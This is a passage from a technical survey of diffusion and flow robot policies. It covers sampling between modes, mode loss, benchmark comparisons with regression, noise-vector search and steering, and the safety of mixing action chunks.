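Dynamic guidance needs a classifier with suitable labels, and it can change the proportions of the modes. Triaridis and colleagues found that it produced some image classes too often. Bhosale and colleagues say that it causes mode collapse, citing a recall of 0.23 for dynamic guidance and 0.51 for their own method, where recall measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers. But the figures come from different base models. The model behind the 0.23 had a recall of only 0.26 without any guidance, so dynamic guidance accounts for little of the difference. On another recall measure, guidance lowered the same model's score from 0.61 to 0.52, which is a clearer loss of variety.

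**Score sharpening** does not need a classifier. Chandran and colleagues estimate the second derivative of the learned score by running the network at slightly shifted inputs, then subtract a small multiple of it from the score. The second derivative is large mainly between modes, so the correction has little effect elsewhere. Out of 100,000 samples, the number that fell between modes dropped from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two.

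On the shape images, sharpening reduced rule violations from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank, mostly noisy images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the share of good images stayed at 92%. Sharpening pushed samples out of the gap but did not always bring them to a mode. A robot policy with the same fault would replace one kind of undemonstrated action with another.

**Score control**, a training penalty from Bhosale and colleagues, discourages overly smooth scores. It roughly halved the one-dimensional error rate, from 0.0052% to 0.0027%, but reduced the grid error rate only from 1.18% to 1.08%. Too strong a penalty increased the errors again.

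Even the larger reductions leave a substantial risk for a policy that samples repeatedly. A 76% reduction lowers the chance of a bad sample from 1.18% to 0.28% per draw. Over 200 independent draws, the chance of at least one bad sample falls from 91% to 43%.

Training a model on its own samples can make errors accumulate. When Aithal and colleagues did this repeatedly on the 25-peak grid, the peaks had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation. Bhosale and colleagues instead reduced errors in images of playing cards from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds by checking each new image against exact rules and adding only the valid ones to the training data. Developers who train a robot policy on its own runs would need a similarly reliable check.

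### Lost modes in diffusion policies

Diffusion policies can also lose modes that are well represented in their data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Push-T, the block-pushing task that Chi and colleagues had used to show that a diffusion policy learns both routes. The block started 180° from its target orientation, so turning it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. Half of every training batch mirrored the other half, so the two directions were exactly balanced.

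They trained ten policies with different random seeds and ran each one 50 times from the same starting position. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies used only one direction. The preferred direction differed between seeds, so the task's geometry did not favour either one. The policies behaved almost as if they had one mode, although a mode that never appears in 50 runs could still have a probability of up to about 6%.

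The same thing happened in six other tasks. In two simulated tasks with two modes, the preferred mode accounted for about 96% of runs. In two tasks with four modes, one mode never appeared. In each of two tasks on a real humanoid robot, the policy always used the same hand, though Zhang and colleagues trained only one policy per task.

They then checked whether the sampler or the network was responsible. For the Push-T starting position, they built an analytical denoiser, which calculates its prediction directly from the demonstrations by averaging their action chunks, with more weight on those more likely to have produced the noisy input. With the same sampler and number of steps, it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 initial noise vectors, its outputs matched 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained policies' outputs matched an average of 2.6.

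They also moved the noisy input along the line from the centre of one mode to the centre of the other and measured how much each denoiser's predicted action changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, this response range was 4.29 for the analytical denoiser and 0.24 for the trained one, so the trained denoiser gave almost the same prediction whichever mode the input was closer to.

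#### Pairing actions with nearby noise

Ordinary diffusion training pairs each demonstrated chunk with random noise. Very similar noisy inputs can therefore come from opposite modes, and squared error teaches the network to predict something close to their average. Zhang and colleagues reduce this conflict by changing the pairing:

1. Train normally until the policy reaches 60% on the task's performance measure, and check that every mode still appears.
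2. For each later batch of B action chunks, draw B noise vectors as usual.
3. Rescale the chunks so that each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within the batch.
4. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal matching, to find the one-to-one pairing of chunks and noise vectors with the smallest total distance.
5. Add the paired noise to each chunk and train the network with the usual loss.

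Suppose a batch contains the actions −1 and +1 and the noise values 0.3 and −0.8. The algorithm pairs −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.3, because the total distance is 0.9, compared with 3.1 for the opposite pairing. Over many batches, negative noise tends to be paired with the left mode and positive noise with the right, so the noise helps predict the mode. The method needs no mode labels and does not change how the trained policy samples.

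On Push-T, the response range rose to 1.93 and the rarer direction went from 2.4% to 35.0% of runs, while the policy performed the task equally well. In the other two simulated tasks with two modes, the rarer mode rose from 3.3% to 20.0% in one and from 4.4% to 33.3% in the other. The missing fourth mode reappeared in both four-mode tasks, and the humanoid used each hand half the time.

These gains sometimes lowered the success rate. In a task where the robot rotated an object to show its QR code, overall success fell from 87% to 73%, and the restored mode worked only 40% of the time. The humanoid's success rates fell from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%. A restored mode therefore may not be a reliable backup when an obstacle blocks the preferred route. The tests also used only valid modes, in roughly equal proportions. In the obstacle example, a method that preserves modes might also preserve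 the trips to the shelf.

#### Too few actions for each observation

Lost modes may also result from a shortage of data. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which an action is valid if its main coordinate lies in one of four separate intervals. Their main comparison fixed the number of training pairs at 1,000 and varied the number of actions per observation. With one action for each of 1,000 observations, the policy largely memorised that action and lost the other three modes. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it used all four modes about equally. The share of draws outside the valid intervals was similar in both cases.

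The policy trained with one action per observation produced fewer than 15 valid actions in 1,000 draws for 58% of the new observations tested. Policies trained with 10 or 100 actions per observation did this badly in under 1% of cases. A collapsed policy can thus return nearly the same invalid action on every draw.

With 100,000 training pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation did as well as the others. Chia and colleagues conclude that collecting several actions per observation helps only when data are sparse. This account fits ordinary robot recordings better than Push-T, where the analytical denoiser appears to have had at least 174 different chunks available for a single starting position.

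### How one smooth denoiser can cause both failures

A denoiser that is too smooth can make a policy sample between modes or lose a mode, depending on when during sampling it responds too weakly to the noisy input. Consider a flow policy with two equally likely modes at −1 and +1. For the first 90% of the sampling time, its denoiser ignores the noisy input and always predicts 0.22, slightly to the right of the true mean of 0. By then, the samples have a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 97.6% of them are to the right of 0. If the denoiser works perfectly from that point on, all of these go to +1, so the policy almost loses the mode at −1 even though it produces no samples between the modes.

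If the denoiser keeps predicting 0.22 until the end, every sample ends at 0.22, in the gap. If it starts to respond near the end but its prediction still changes too gradually around 0, most samples reach a mode, but those closest to the boundary stay between the two modes.

This matches where the two studies found excessive smoothness. Zhang and colleagues measured a weak response at the noise level where the modes begin to separate, and their policies lost modes. Aithal and colleagues found the score too smooth in the last steps, and their models sampled between modes. Neither study tested the combined explanation, but it suggests that tests of a remedy should measure both the share of samples in each mode and the share outside all of them. Dynamic guidance could reduce the share outside the modes while making the split among modes more uneven, because it strengthens whichever mode is already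 most likely.

The memorising policies of Chia and colleagues show that a description of a network as "too smooth" has to specify which input it is smooth in. A network's output can vary very little with the noise but change abruptly from one observation to the next.

### What carries over to robot actions

Several conditions that increased sampling between modes in the toy experiments are common in robotics. Zhang and colleagues had 206 demonstrations for each simulated task, compared with 50,000 points for three Gaussian peaks. Many flow policies take about ten steps instead of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the modes of robot actions lie closer together than those of images.

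A diffusion policy that memorises its training data may rarely sample between modes, but it can repeat a movement that does not fit a new scene. In the cup-grasping experiments of *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), the cup sometimes stood between positions used in training. The policy then repeated one of its training sequences almost exactly, rather than interpolating to produce an intermediate movement.

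Aithal and colleagues found that a shape image with two squares lay between valid images in the network's internal representation, even though it was not a pixel-by-pixel average of them. A robot policy might similarly combine the start of one strategy with the end of another, and a test that checks only for actions numerically between two modes would miss this. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists more ways between-mode samples can fail on a robot, including collisions, impossible contacts and violated joint limits.

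Datres and colleagues came closest to directly counting invalid paths between modes in a policy. In their four simulated navigation tasks, a flow policy plans a complete 60-step path around obstacles from one image. In the tasks with two and four modes, the fraction of invalid paths between modes was negligible, and the policy succeeded in 100% and 99% of runs. In the two tasks with 16 modes, the fraction was 0.46 and 0.55, and success fell to 47% and 41%, although the policy still represented all 16 modes in the first and 15 in the second. The sampler was also less steep in these two tasks, as the smoothness explanation predicts.

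Datres and colleagues call these figures "interpolation bridge fractions" and estimate them from transitions between modes, so they may differ from the share of ordinary random draws that land between modes. If every path that lands between modes fails, the success rates imply that such paths make up at most 53% and 59% of runs.

In the clearest result on a physical robot, Datres and colleagues found that a regression policy averaged the two modes of a tissue-grasping task and never succeeded. For generative policies, the humanoid tests by Zhang and colleagues show lost modes but not actions between modes, because they assigned every run to the mode the robot attempted.

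## Benchmark comparisons with deterministic regression

Developers have reason to accept the risk of sampling a bad action only if sampling makes a robot better at its tasks. Pan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that regression policies performed about as well as generative policies on most standard benchmarks, and that the ability to represent several modes did not explain the remaining advantage of generative policies.

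### Results with matched networks

The study covers 28 simulated benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the policy receives object positions, camera images, 3D point clouds, or images with a written instruction. Pan and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons favoured generative policies by giving them more modern networks, so they trained the same network as both a generative policy and a regression policy. For the regression version, they fixed the noise and time inputs at zero and trained the network to predict the action directly. They tried three network designs on most tasks and fine-tuned π0 on the language tasks.

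Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks. With object positions as input and the best network for each method, flow and regression scored 0.98 and 0.95 on Push-T, and 1.00 and 0.98 on Kitchen, where a robot arm completes four chores. The gap was wider on Tool-Hang, which requires very precise positioning (0.86 and 0.68), and on Transport, a long task that requires coordination (0.88 and 0.68). With camera images, flow scored lower than regression on Transport (0.84 and 0.94) but much higher on Tool-Hang (0.78 and 0.44).

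Regression performs nearly as well as flow only with a suitable network. On Tool-Hang with images, regression scored 0.28 and flow 0.78 with one network design, but 0.44 and 0.54 with another. A developer who switched from flow to regression without reconsidering the network could lose far more performance than the overall comparison suggests.

Mazza, Datres and colleagues later made a similar comparison in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* and also found regression competitive, although results varied widely between tasks. On Push-T with images, regression scored 0.66 and flow 0.78. In a task with two blocks and two targets, regression reached 1.99 targets on average, while flow reached 1.61 at its best and 0.47 by the end of training.

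### Three tests for several modes

Pan and colleagues used three tests to check whether several modes explained the success of the flow policies.

Many actions were sampled at each of several ambiguous states, where multiple modes seemed most likely, such as a Push-T position on the block's axis of symmetry. At each state, the samples formed a single cluster, and on Push-T every sampled path went around the same side of the block. Actions that later led to success were spread evenly through each cluster.

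**Zero noise and averaged samples.** Each flow policy was tested with random noise, with the noise fixed at zero, and with the average of 64 sampled actions. The respective scores were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.95 on Push-T, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 on Kitchen, and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 on Tool-Hang. If the policies often had widely separated modes, averaging should have lowered the scores much more. In the obstacle example, the average of 64 samples would lie inside the obstacle about 99.9% of the time.

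Running a flow policy trained on Tool-Hang with zero noise, and keeping only the successful runs, produced a new dataset with one action for each observation. Flow still beat regression on this dataset, 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the human demonstrations. The gap fell from 20 points to 8, so variation among the human demonstrators may explain part of the original gap. A flow policy may also be easier for another flow policy to imitate.

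Demonstrators may have used several strategies even when a policy's samples form a single cluster. As Zhang and colleagues found, diffusion policies can lose one Push-T direction even when the data are exactly balanced, and averaging samples from a policy that has lost a mode does little harm.

Measuring success over whole runs can also hide a few dangerous junctions. Averaging lowered the score by 2 to 4 points on all three tasks. Pan and colleagues reasonably treat this as a minor loss of performance, but if the extra failures were collisions, they would be a serious safety problem.

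### A two-step policy without random sampling

To find out what does explain the advantage, Pan and colleagues built the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which adds noise during training but uses none when it runs. Its network π takes an observation o, a draft action and a time, and returns an action. The training loss has two parts:

L = E ‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + E ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

The first part is ordinary regression with an empty draft. In the second, the network receives the demonstrated action a, shrunk slightly and mixed with a little Gaussian noise z, and learns to recover a. At deployment, the policy runs the network twice:

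a₀ = π(o, 0, 0), then a₁ = π(o, 0.9a₀, 0.9)

The robot executes a₁. The same observation always gives the same action.

MIP needed both training noise and a second step to reach its 80% success rate on Tool-Hang, averaged over three network designs. Removing either one lowered success to 54%. When the first step had no training target of its own, success fell to 42%.

The same pattern appeared, with smaller differences, on LIBERO, a set of 130 manipulation tasks with written instructions. The table gives success rates in percent for versions of π0 that Pan and colleagues fine-tuned on it:

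| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Regression, absolute error | 95.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 62.4 |
| Flow, 10 steps | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |
| MIP, 2 steps | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 82.2 |

Averaged over the four columns, MIP scored 92.7%, flow 92.5% and squared-error regression 90.6%. Absolute-error regression scored lowest in this comparison, but on Tool-Hang, switching from squared to absolute error raised regression's success rate from 50% to 76% with one network and from 31% to 44% with another.

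*OGPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning generative policies, describes MIP as the simplest design that keeps the performance benefits of flow. But MIP was not reliable with every network. With one network design on the image-based task Square, its best checkpoint succeeded in 90% of runs, while its last five checkpoints averaged 4%.

MIP does not always prevent averaging either. In the obstacle example, its first step returns the conditional mean, −0.08. The second step receives 0.9 × (−0.08) = −0.072, and a perfect network would return −1, because the noisy input is far more likely to have come from −1 than from +1. A trained network might not, because the input is more than eight standard deviations from anything it received in training. If exactly half of the demonstrators had passed on each side and none had hit the shelf, even a perfect network would return 0 at both steps, causing a collision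 with the obstacle.

### Manifold adherence

Prediction error on held-out demonstrations did not explain why flow and MIP did better. With one network on Tool-Hang, regression had a validation loss of 0.084 and succeeded in 18% of runs. Flow's loss was slightly worse, at 0.089, but it succeeded in 68%.

Validation data come from the experts' own runs, whereas a robot's small errors carry it to states that the experts never visited. Pan and colleagues therefore perturbed the robot to reach such states and measured how closely each policy's action resembled what experts had done nearby. They call this resemblance manifold adherence. The measurement has three steps:

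1. Find the training states nearest to the perturbed state.
2. Put the expert actions from those states into the columns of a matrix A.
3. Compute the distance from the policy's action a to the closest combination of those columns, min over c of ‖a − Ac‖.

Suppose the nearby expert actions are (1, 0) and (2, 0). A predicted action of (1.5, 0.3) has an error of 0.3, because neither expert action has a vertical component. On Tool-Hang, flow and MIP had smaller errors of this kind than regression.

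Pan and colleagues suggest that repeated computation helps pull an action back towards the experts' actions. Regression predicts an action in one pass, so it cannot revise an unusual prediction. Flow and MIP feed their drafts back into a network trained to turn noisy expert actions into clean ones. Without noise in training, the network would receive only perfect drafts, and its own imperfect drafts would differ from its training data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Well-trained regression should also learn to stay near the experts' actions, and they know of no mechanism that explains why the iterative policies do so more strongly.

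A policy can have good manifold adherence and still be unsafe, because the measure detects movements unlike anything the experts did but can miss averaging between modes. If the neighbours include both a left-hand and a right-hand path around an obstacle, their average is a combination of the two, so a policy that follows it into the obstacle has an error of zero.

A developer who shortens sampling to save time can turn a generative policy back into a regression policy. In a Push-T illustration from the same study, flow samples ran straight into the block with few steps and went round it with more. Pan and colleagues present this as better manifold adherence, but averaging over the two routes with few steps would produce the same result. In the obstacle example, a perfect flow network limited to one step returns −0.08 for every noise value, because the first velocity points at the overall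 mean.

### When demonstrations conflict

Pan and colleagues accept that regression fails when experts act differently in the same state. In their illustration with such data, a flow policy learned both behaviours, while regression predicted actions between them. They argue that the benchmarks rarely contain such cases because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few. Experts who choose different routes usually have slightly different observations, so a policy can fit both routes by switching quickly from one to the other as the observation changes. In their experiments, flow and regression both appeared to learn such switches.

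Chia and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation where a robot unloads boxes from a truck. At randomly chosen states, they collected ten possible continuations from the automated demonstrator, instead of recording one action at every state. The two datasets had the same number of training pairs. In one scene, ten samples from the resulting policy covered three of the four possible grasps, while ten from a conventionally trained policy covered only one. Collecting data this way took about 30 times as much computation.

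Mazza and colleagues estimated how many modes the standard datasets contain. For each of 1,000 states, they gathered similar states from other demonstrations, fitted a probability distribution to the actions that followed, and counted its peaks. On artificial tasks with 2, 4 and 16 modes, the estimates were within 1% of the true number. For sequences of ten actions, they estimated 1.07 modes for Push-T, 1.01 for LIBERO and 1.14 for Kitchen.

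These estimates are averages over states. An average of 1.01 modes could mean that one state in a hundred has two modes, and a robot may pass through hundreds of states in a run. The estimates help explain why regression scores well, but they don't rule out a few states where averaging the modes would be dangerous.

The clearest evidence for generative policies comes from the four navigation tasks that Mazza and colleagues designed to have conflicting demonstrations. Regression never succeeded, whereas flow succeeded in more than 90% of attempts with two or four modes and in just under half with 16.

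In one test with a surgical robot, the instrument had to grasp bowel tissue on one side or the other of a sensitive region, which might represent a tumour. The 90 demonstrations were split equally between the sides, and the policy received only four numbers as its observation, so similar observations often came with opposite actions. Regression failed in all 20 of its trials. A generative policy that had collapsed to grasping on only one side succeeded in 85% of its trials, so the policy needed to commit to one demonstrated grasp but did not need to represent both.

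Two more studies find that sampling alone does not make a policy reliable when strategies conflict. *From Noise to Control* (2026) reports that a standard diffusion policy generally beat regression on tasks with several modes, but did markedly worse when the strategies required very different movements. The diffusion driving policy in *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) could represent conflicting left and right turns but was inconsistent in complex city driving. To address this, the paper proposes training the network on regression as well, while still sampling actions at deployment.

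Some evidence that seems to favour multimodal policies has another explanation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a task with a 1 mm tolerance on which implicit behavioural cloning, which can represent several modes, succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and squared-error regression in 6.7%. This is the kind of high-precision task on which Pan and colleagues found an advantage without finding several modes. They also added noise and occasional delays to Tool-Hang demonstrations to make them more varied. Averaged over three networks, flow's lead over regression was 13 points on these data and 25 points on demonstrations by skilled people. However, delays vary the timing of a movement and do not create two routes round an obstacle.

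*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts randomness to the parts of a task where demonstrators differ. The policy starts from a mixture (1 − w)h + wz, where h is the robot's recent actions, z is Gaussian noise and w is a learned weight between 0 and 1. An additional training loss raises w where similar histories led to different actions, and the rest of the loss pulls w towards zero elsewhere. In a navigation task with four routes, the policy used all four, while a deterministic policy tended to keep to one and could hit obstacles by averaging between routes. On physical robots, Jia and colleagues report a 16.67% higher success rate than ordinary flow matching and 83.2% less delay. Such a policy would make fewer random decisions, but the remaining ones occur where demonstrators differ, and samples there can still fall between modes.

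### What the comparisons mean for safety

A success rate does not distinguish a robot that stops short of its goal from one that hits a person. Regression has a success rate of zero on two tasks from Mazza and colleagues, but the consequences of failure are very different. In the navigation task, which has 16 goals evenly spaced around the start, the average of all the routes would barely leave the start, so the robot would fail by stopping short, without necessarily touching anything. In the surgical task, the average of the two grasps lies in the forbidden region.

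A regression policy's main safety advantage is that it is repeatable. If engineers can recreate the observation, they can reproduce the unsafe action, correct the policy and check the correction. But the robot also repeats the mistake whenever the observation recurs. If 1,000 robots with the same regression policy met the obstacle example, all 1,000 would collide, whereas with a perfect sampler about ten would hit the shelf.

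A deterministic policy reliably repeats an action only when the observation is almost exactly the same. On Kitchen, Pan and colleagues found that regression policies completed the chores in about as many different orders as flow policies, because small differences between runs changed the action. When they perturbed the robot slightly on Push-T, the regression policy's action changed about twice as much as the flow policy's. A deterministic robot that passed safely on the left yesterday may take a different path today because of a small change in the camera image.

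Running a trained flow policy with zero noise is a third option. It removes the random draw without retraining, and it cost at most 2 percentage points in the tests by Pan and colleagues. The table shows what perfect networks would do in the obstacle example and in a balanced version with no trips to the shelf:

| Method | 55% left, 44% right, 1% shelf | 50% left, 50% right |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | Hits obstacle | Hits obstacle |
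| MIP | Passes left | Hits obstacle |
| Flow, random noise | Hits shelf in 1% of draws | Passes on a random side |
| Flow, zero noise | Passes left | Hits obstacle |
| Flow, mean of 64 samples | Hits obstacle almost always | Hits obstacle almost always |

With one-dimensional actions, zero noise leads to the median of the demonstrations. In the first column that median is −1, so the policy avoids the shelf. In the balanced case, zero noise lies on the boundary between the modes, and the path never leaves the middle. A trained network is rarely perfectly symmetric, but mirroring the training data, a common way to enlarge a dataset, could make it nearly symmetric. With any fixed noise value well away from the boundary, the policy would pass safely every time, and developers can search for a value that performs well.

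Zero noise may also be unlike the inputs the network was trained on. The noise vector in π0.5 has 1,024 random Gaussian entries, so its length is about 32 and practically never close to zero. Pan and colleagues show that trained networks still worked with zero noise on three benchmarks, but the scores do not establish that the resulting actions are safer.

### How to compare safety directly

A direct comparison would run the same flow network with random noise, zero noise and fixed noise chosen by search, alongside regression and MIP policies with the same architecture and training data. It would start every method from the same states and record collisions, excessive forces and entries into forbidden regions separately from unfinished tasks. Mazza and colleagues made this distinction in their surgical test by counting grasps of the sensitive region separately.

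Isolating the effect of the sampled noise requires many runs from each starting state. *ESP* (2026) fixes the simulator's initial state for each of six LIBERO tasks and runs the policy 32 times with different noise. A flow policy succeeded in 155 of the 192 runs. Since the 37 failures are not a multiple of 32, the policy must have both succeeded and failed from the same start on at least one task. Adding zero-noise runs and a collision count would make this a safety test.

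Researchers should report results for each scene as well as the average, because the average can hide a scene where the policy always collides. In a deterministic simulator, one run per scene is enough for a regression policy, so researchers could use the remaining runs for more scenes.

The scenes should also make the demonstrated routes conflict by placing an obstacle between them. Chia and colleagues' method can add several actions for the same observation to the data, and varying their proportions from 50:50 to 99:1 would test averaging, ties and rare modes. Researchers could then block a route after training, as *From Noise to Control* does when it changes scenes so that most demonstrated strategies no longer work. A deterministic policy might perform best before the change and worst after it.

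## How much the random draw matters in pretrained policies and on real robots

The random draw can matter a great deal, although Pan and colleagues found little effect on a policy's success when they fixed the noise at zero. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) left trained policies unchanged but replaced the fresh noise in each call with a single vector found by search. The best vector beat random noise on 46 of the 51 tasks tested (47 simulated and four on a real robot arm).

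### Searching for a noise vector

Patil and colleagues call a candidate vector a lottery ticket, and one that beats random noise a golden ticket. Their simplest search has three steps:

1. Draw many noise vectors from the usual Gaussian distribution.
2. For each vector, run the robot from several starting states, use that vector in every call to the policy, and average the rewards.
3. Keep the vector with the highest average and compare it with random noise from new starting states.

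A second method, the cross-entropy method, shifts the Gaussian towards the best-scoring vectors after each round and draws the next candidates from it. Both methods need only the ability to set the noise and watch the result. The searches ranged from six vectors for one real task to 5,000 for some simulated ones.

The largest gain in simulation came from GR00T N1.5, a VLA whose success rate at putting an eggplant in a sink rose from 21% with random noise to 100% with the best vector. Three separate searches on the same task found vectors that succeeded 64% to 76% of the time, so the 100% was partly luck. Of the five tasks without an improvement, three already had a 100% success rate. On the other two, the best vector lowered success from 52% to 43% on Square and from 62% to 60% on Threading.

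The table gives the results on a real Franka arm:

| Task | Random noise | Best fixed vector | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 80% | 98% | 18 points | 23% | 50 |
| Assemble a piston | 60% | 88% | 28 points | 47% | 25 |
| Pick up a banana | 50% | 68% | 18 points | 36% | 50 |
| Push a cup | 40% | 100% | 60 points | 150% | 10 |

The 18% and 28% gains are differences in percentage points, although the paper's introduction calls them relative. Each search took less than an hour of robot time.

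### How much the draws differ

The search on the cube task also found a noise vector with which the policy succeeded in only 2 of 50 runs. The same policy therefore picked up the cube 98%, 80% or 4% of the time, depending only on the noise. Anyone who controls the noise fed to a robot's policy could make the robot fail reliably without changing the network's weights.

These figures exaggerate the difference between single draws, because a fixed vector repeats the same tendency in every call. With fresh noise, a robot that misses a grasp gets a different draw on its next attempt. This may explain why only 2.5% of 200 randomly chosen vectors beat fresh noise on the simulated task Can. On one task with π0, though, more than half did. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) has more direct evidence about single draws. For the same observation and policy, the action chunk's error relative to the demonstration varied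 substantially between noise vectors.

Some draws also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In a simulated task called Avoiding, a robot must pass three rows of obstacles to reach a finish line, and the demonstrations contain two routes. The trained policy often took other routes. When Patil and colleagues ran it with 300 different fixed vectors, a few vectors led to a route that was not in the demonstrations.

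Patil and colleagues treat this variety as an advantage, because an operator can choose the preferred route. They also point out that a fixed vector can only bring out behaviour the policy can already produce. But that includes behaviour absent from the demonstrations, and a search that rewards only success could select it. Developers can reduce this danger by rescoring the recorded runs for collisions or excessive force, which random search allows without running the robot again.

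### Why a vector that works in one scene can fail in another

The same noise vector can produce different actions in different scenes, because the action also depends on the observation. In the obstacle example, the boundary between the two sides is at 0.13, so noise of 0.5 leads to the right. In a scene where 80% of demonstrators passed on the left, the boundary would be at 0.84, and the same noise would lead to the left.

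Patil and colleagues tested vectors on tasks other than the ones they had searched on. With one vector, SmolVLA, a small VLA, succeeded in every run of two LIBERO-Goal tasks and failed in every run of four others, where it had succeeded 52% to 86% of the time with random noise. In each of three LIBERO suites, even the vector with the best average over all ten tasks did worse than random noise (79.0% against 81.6%, 80.0% against 92.0%, and 77.8% against 80.4%). Searching on several tasks at once worked better. A single vector found this way raised average success on opening and closing a drawer from 74.5% to 97.8%.

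A search can also choose a vector that succeeded by luck. For SmolVLA, Patil and colleagues tried more than 1,000 vectors per suite, with at most five starting states for each. A vector that succeeds 70% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so about 170 of 1,000 such vectors would succeed in all five trials. Testing the chosen vector on new starting states can reveal this error, but only for scenes that resemble those in the test.

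### Why zero noise seemed to make no difference

Zero noise is also a fixed vector, but nobody selected it for its performance. Pan and colleagues compared this single vector with random noise, whereas Patil and colleagues reported the best of up to 5,000 vectors. Both results can be true of the same policy if most vectors are mediocre and a few are excellent.

Base success rates explain part of the difference. The policies that Pan and colleagues tested were already almost perfect on two of the three tasks, so they had little room to improve. The largest simulated gains from golden tickets started from success rates between 21% and 43%. But a low starting rate doesn't guarantee a large gain, since success rose only from 11% to 19% on Transport and fell on Square. Several LIBERO tasks also gained a lot from a higher start, going from about 80% to 100%. Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues' third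 task, started at about 80% as well, so it might have a golden ticket too.

Model size explains less, since a four-layer network with 256 units per layer improved from 38.5% to 96% on a simulated picking task, and much larger VLAs improved too. The search is the most likely explanation, but neither team reports testing both zero noise and a searched vector on the same policy.

Zero noise may also bias actions unusually little. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) finds that noise pushes a VLA's actions in a consistent direction that closely follows the noise's average over the chunk's steps. In the simplest Gaussian case, zero noise gives no push, and the pushes from fresh noise tend to cancel over many calls. A constant nonzero vector pushes the same way every time, which can correct a policy's systematic error or make it worse. The study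 links such pushes to stacking failures and reduces the pushes by training the network to give consistent predictions for each noise vector and its negative.

### Choosing the noise for each observation

If the best noise differs between scenes, a second network can choose it from the observation. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this idea DSRL. They treat the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment, so that the noise vector becomes the action for reinforcement learning to choose. One variant trains three networks:

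1. One estimates the long-term reward of each robot action, using recorded experience.
2. Another estimates the value of a noise vector, by learning to predict the first network's estimate for the action that this vector produces.
3. The last chooses noise vectors to which the second network gives a high value.

This arrangement saves robot time because many noise vectors lead to almost the same action, so a single trial provides information about all of them. A simpler variant, which learns the value of noise directly, raised a real arm's success at placing a cube in a bowl from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 after about 40 training runs. With π0, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20. On a simulated LIBERO task, π0's success rate rose from about 20% to nearly 100%.

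Wagenmaker and colleagues also steered policies of different sizes, and all of them improved. Two had almost the same success before steering, but the larger one improved faster, perhaps because it had learned more ways of doing the task. A policy trained on inexperienced operators' demonstrations started lower but caught up with the others. However, when DSRL had to learn from recorded data alone, success stayed at zero on two of ten benchmarks.

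Choosing noise for each observation is not always better than using one constant vector. π0 takes 1,600 noise values per action chunk, but DSRL normally chooses only 32 and repeats them over all 50 steps. When Patil and colleagues had DSRL choose all 1,600 values, it failed to improve π0 on three LIBERO tasks. Random search for one constant vector learned about as fast as the 32-value version. They acknowledge that a well-tuned DSRL may do better.

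Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that learning from recorded data needs no further restriction on the search over noise vectors, because a diffusion policy turns any noise vector into an action that resembles its training data. The undemonstrated route in Avoiding is a counterexample, and so are samples that fall between modes. Random sampling rarely draws the noise that produces these actions, but a learned noise chooser could select it every time. A reward that penalised collisions would discourage this, but one that recorded only task success might not if the robot could graze something and still finish.

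### When consecutive chunks choose different modes

A sequence of draws can be unsafe even when each draw is safe on its own. In an example from Black and colleagues, one action chunk passes above an obstacle and the next passes below it. The policy starts computing the second chunk after step 3 and needs seven steps to finish. The robot keeps moving along the upper path during that time, so at step 11 it would have to jump to the lower one.

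Suppose the two paths are 10 cm apart when the policy switches between them, and the robot receives a position command every 20 milliseconds. Making this jump between commands would require an acceleration of roughly 0.1/0.02² = 250 m/s², about 25 times gravity. A real arm cannot do this, so it jerks, overshoots or stops.

Temporal ensembling smooths the motion by averaging all the actions that different chunks predict for the same moment. A simple version averages the new prediction with the previous one:

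a = λ a_new + (1 − λ) a_old

With λ = 0.5, averaging a chunk that passes the obstacle at −1 with one that passes it at +1 produces a command to drive to 0, its middle. Two independent draws land on opposite sides with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.44, or 48%. The danger is greatest before the robot has committed to a side.

In Black and colleagues' simulated tests, temporal ensembling performed poorly even without delay. They had trained the policies on data from several experts with different strategies, so averaging often mixed incompatible plans. On their real robots, with an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Averaging can work well when the chunks agree. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) found that it helped on several simulated tasks and reduced performance on two of seven.

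The same paper shows how much repeated sampling can lower a policy's success rate. One Push-T policy succeeded in 64% of runs when it executed whole chunks, but in only 49% when it drew a new chunk at every step, even though redrawing let it use more recent observations. With strong disturbances added to the robot's movements, redrawing at every step worked better, succeeding in 30% of runs compared with 13% for whole chunks. The robot therefore needs to react to surprises without changing its plan each time.

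### Selecting a chunk that continues the plan

Bidirectional Decoding draws many chunks at each step and executes the start of the one that best fits two criteria. Backward coherence prefers chunks close to the previous choice. Its penalty is

L_B = Σ ρ^k ‖new_k − old_k‖

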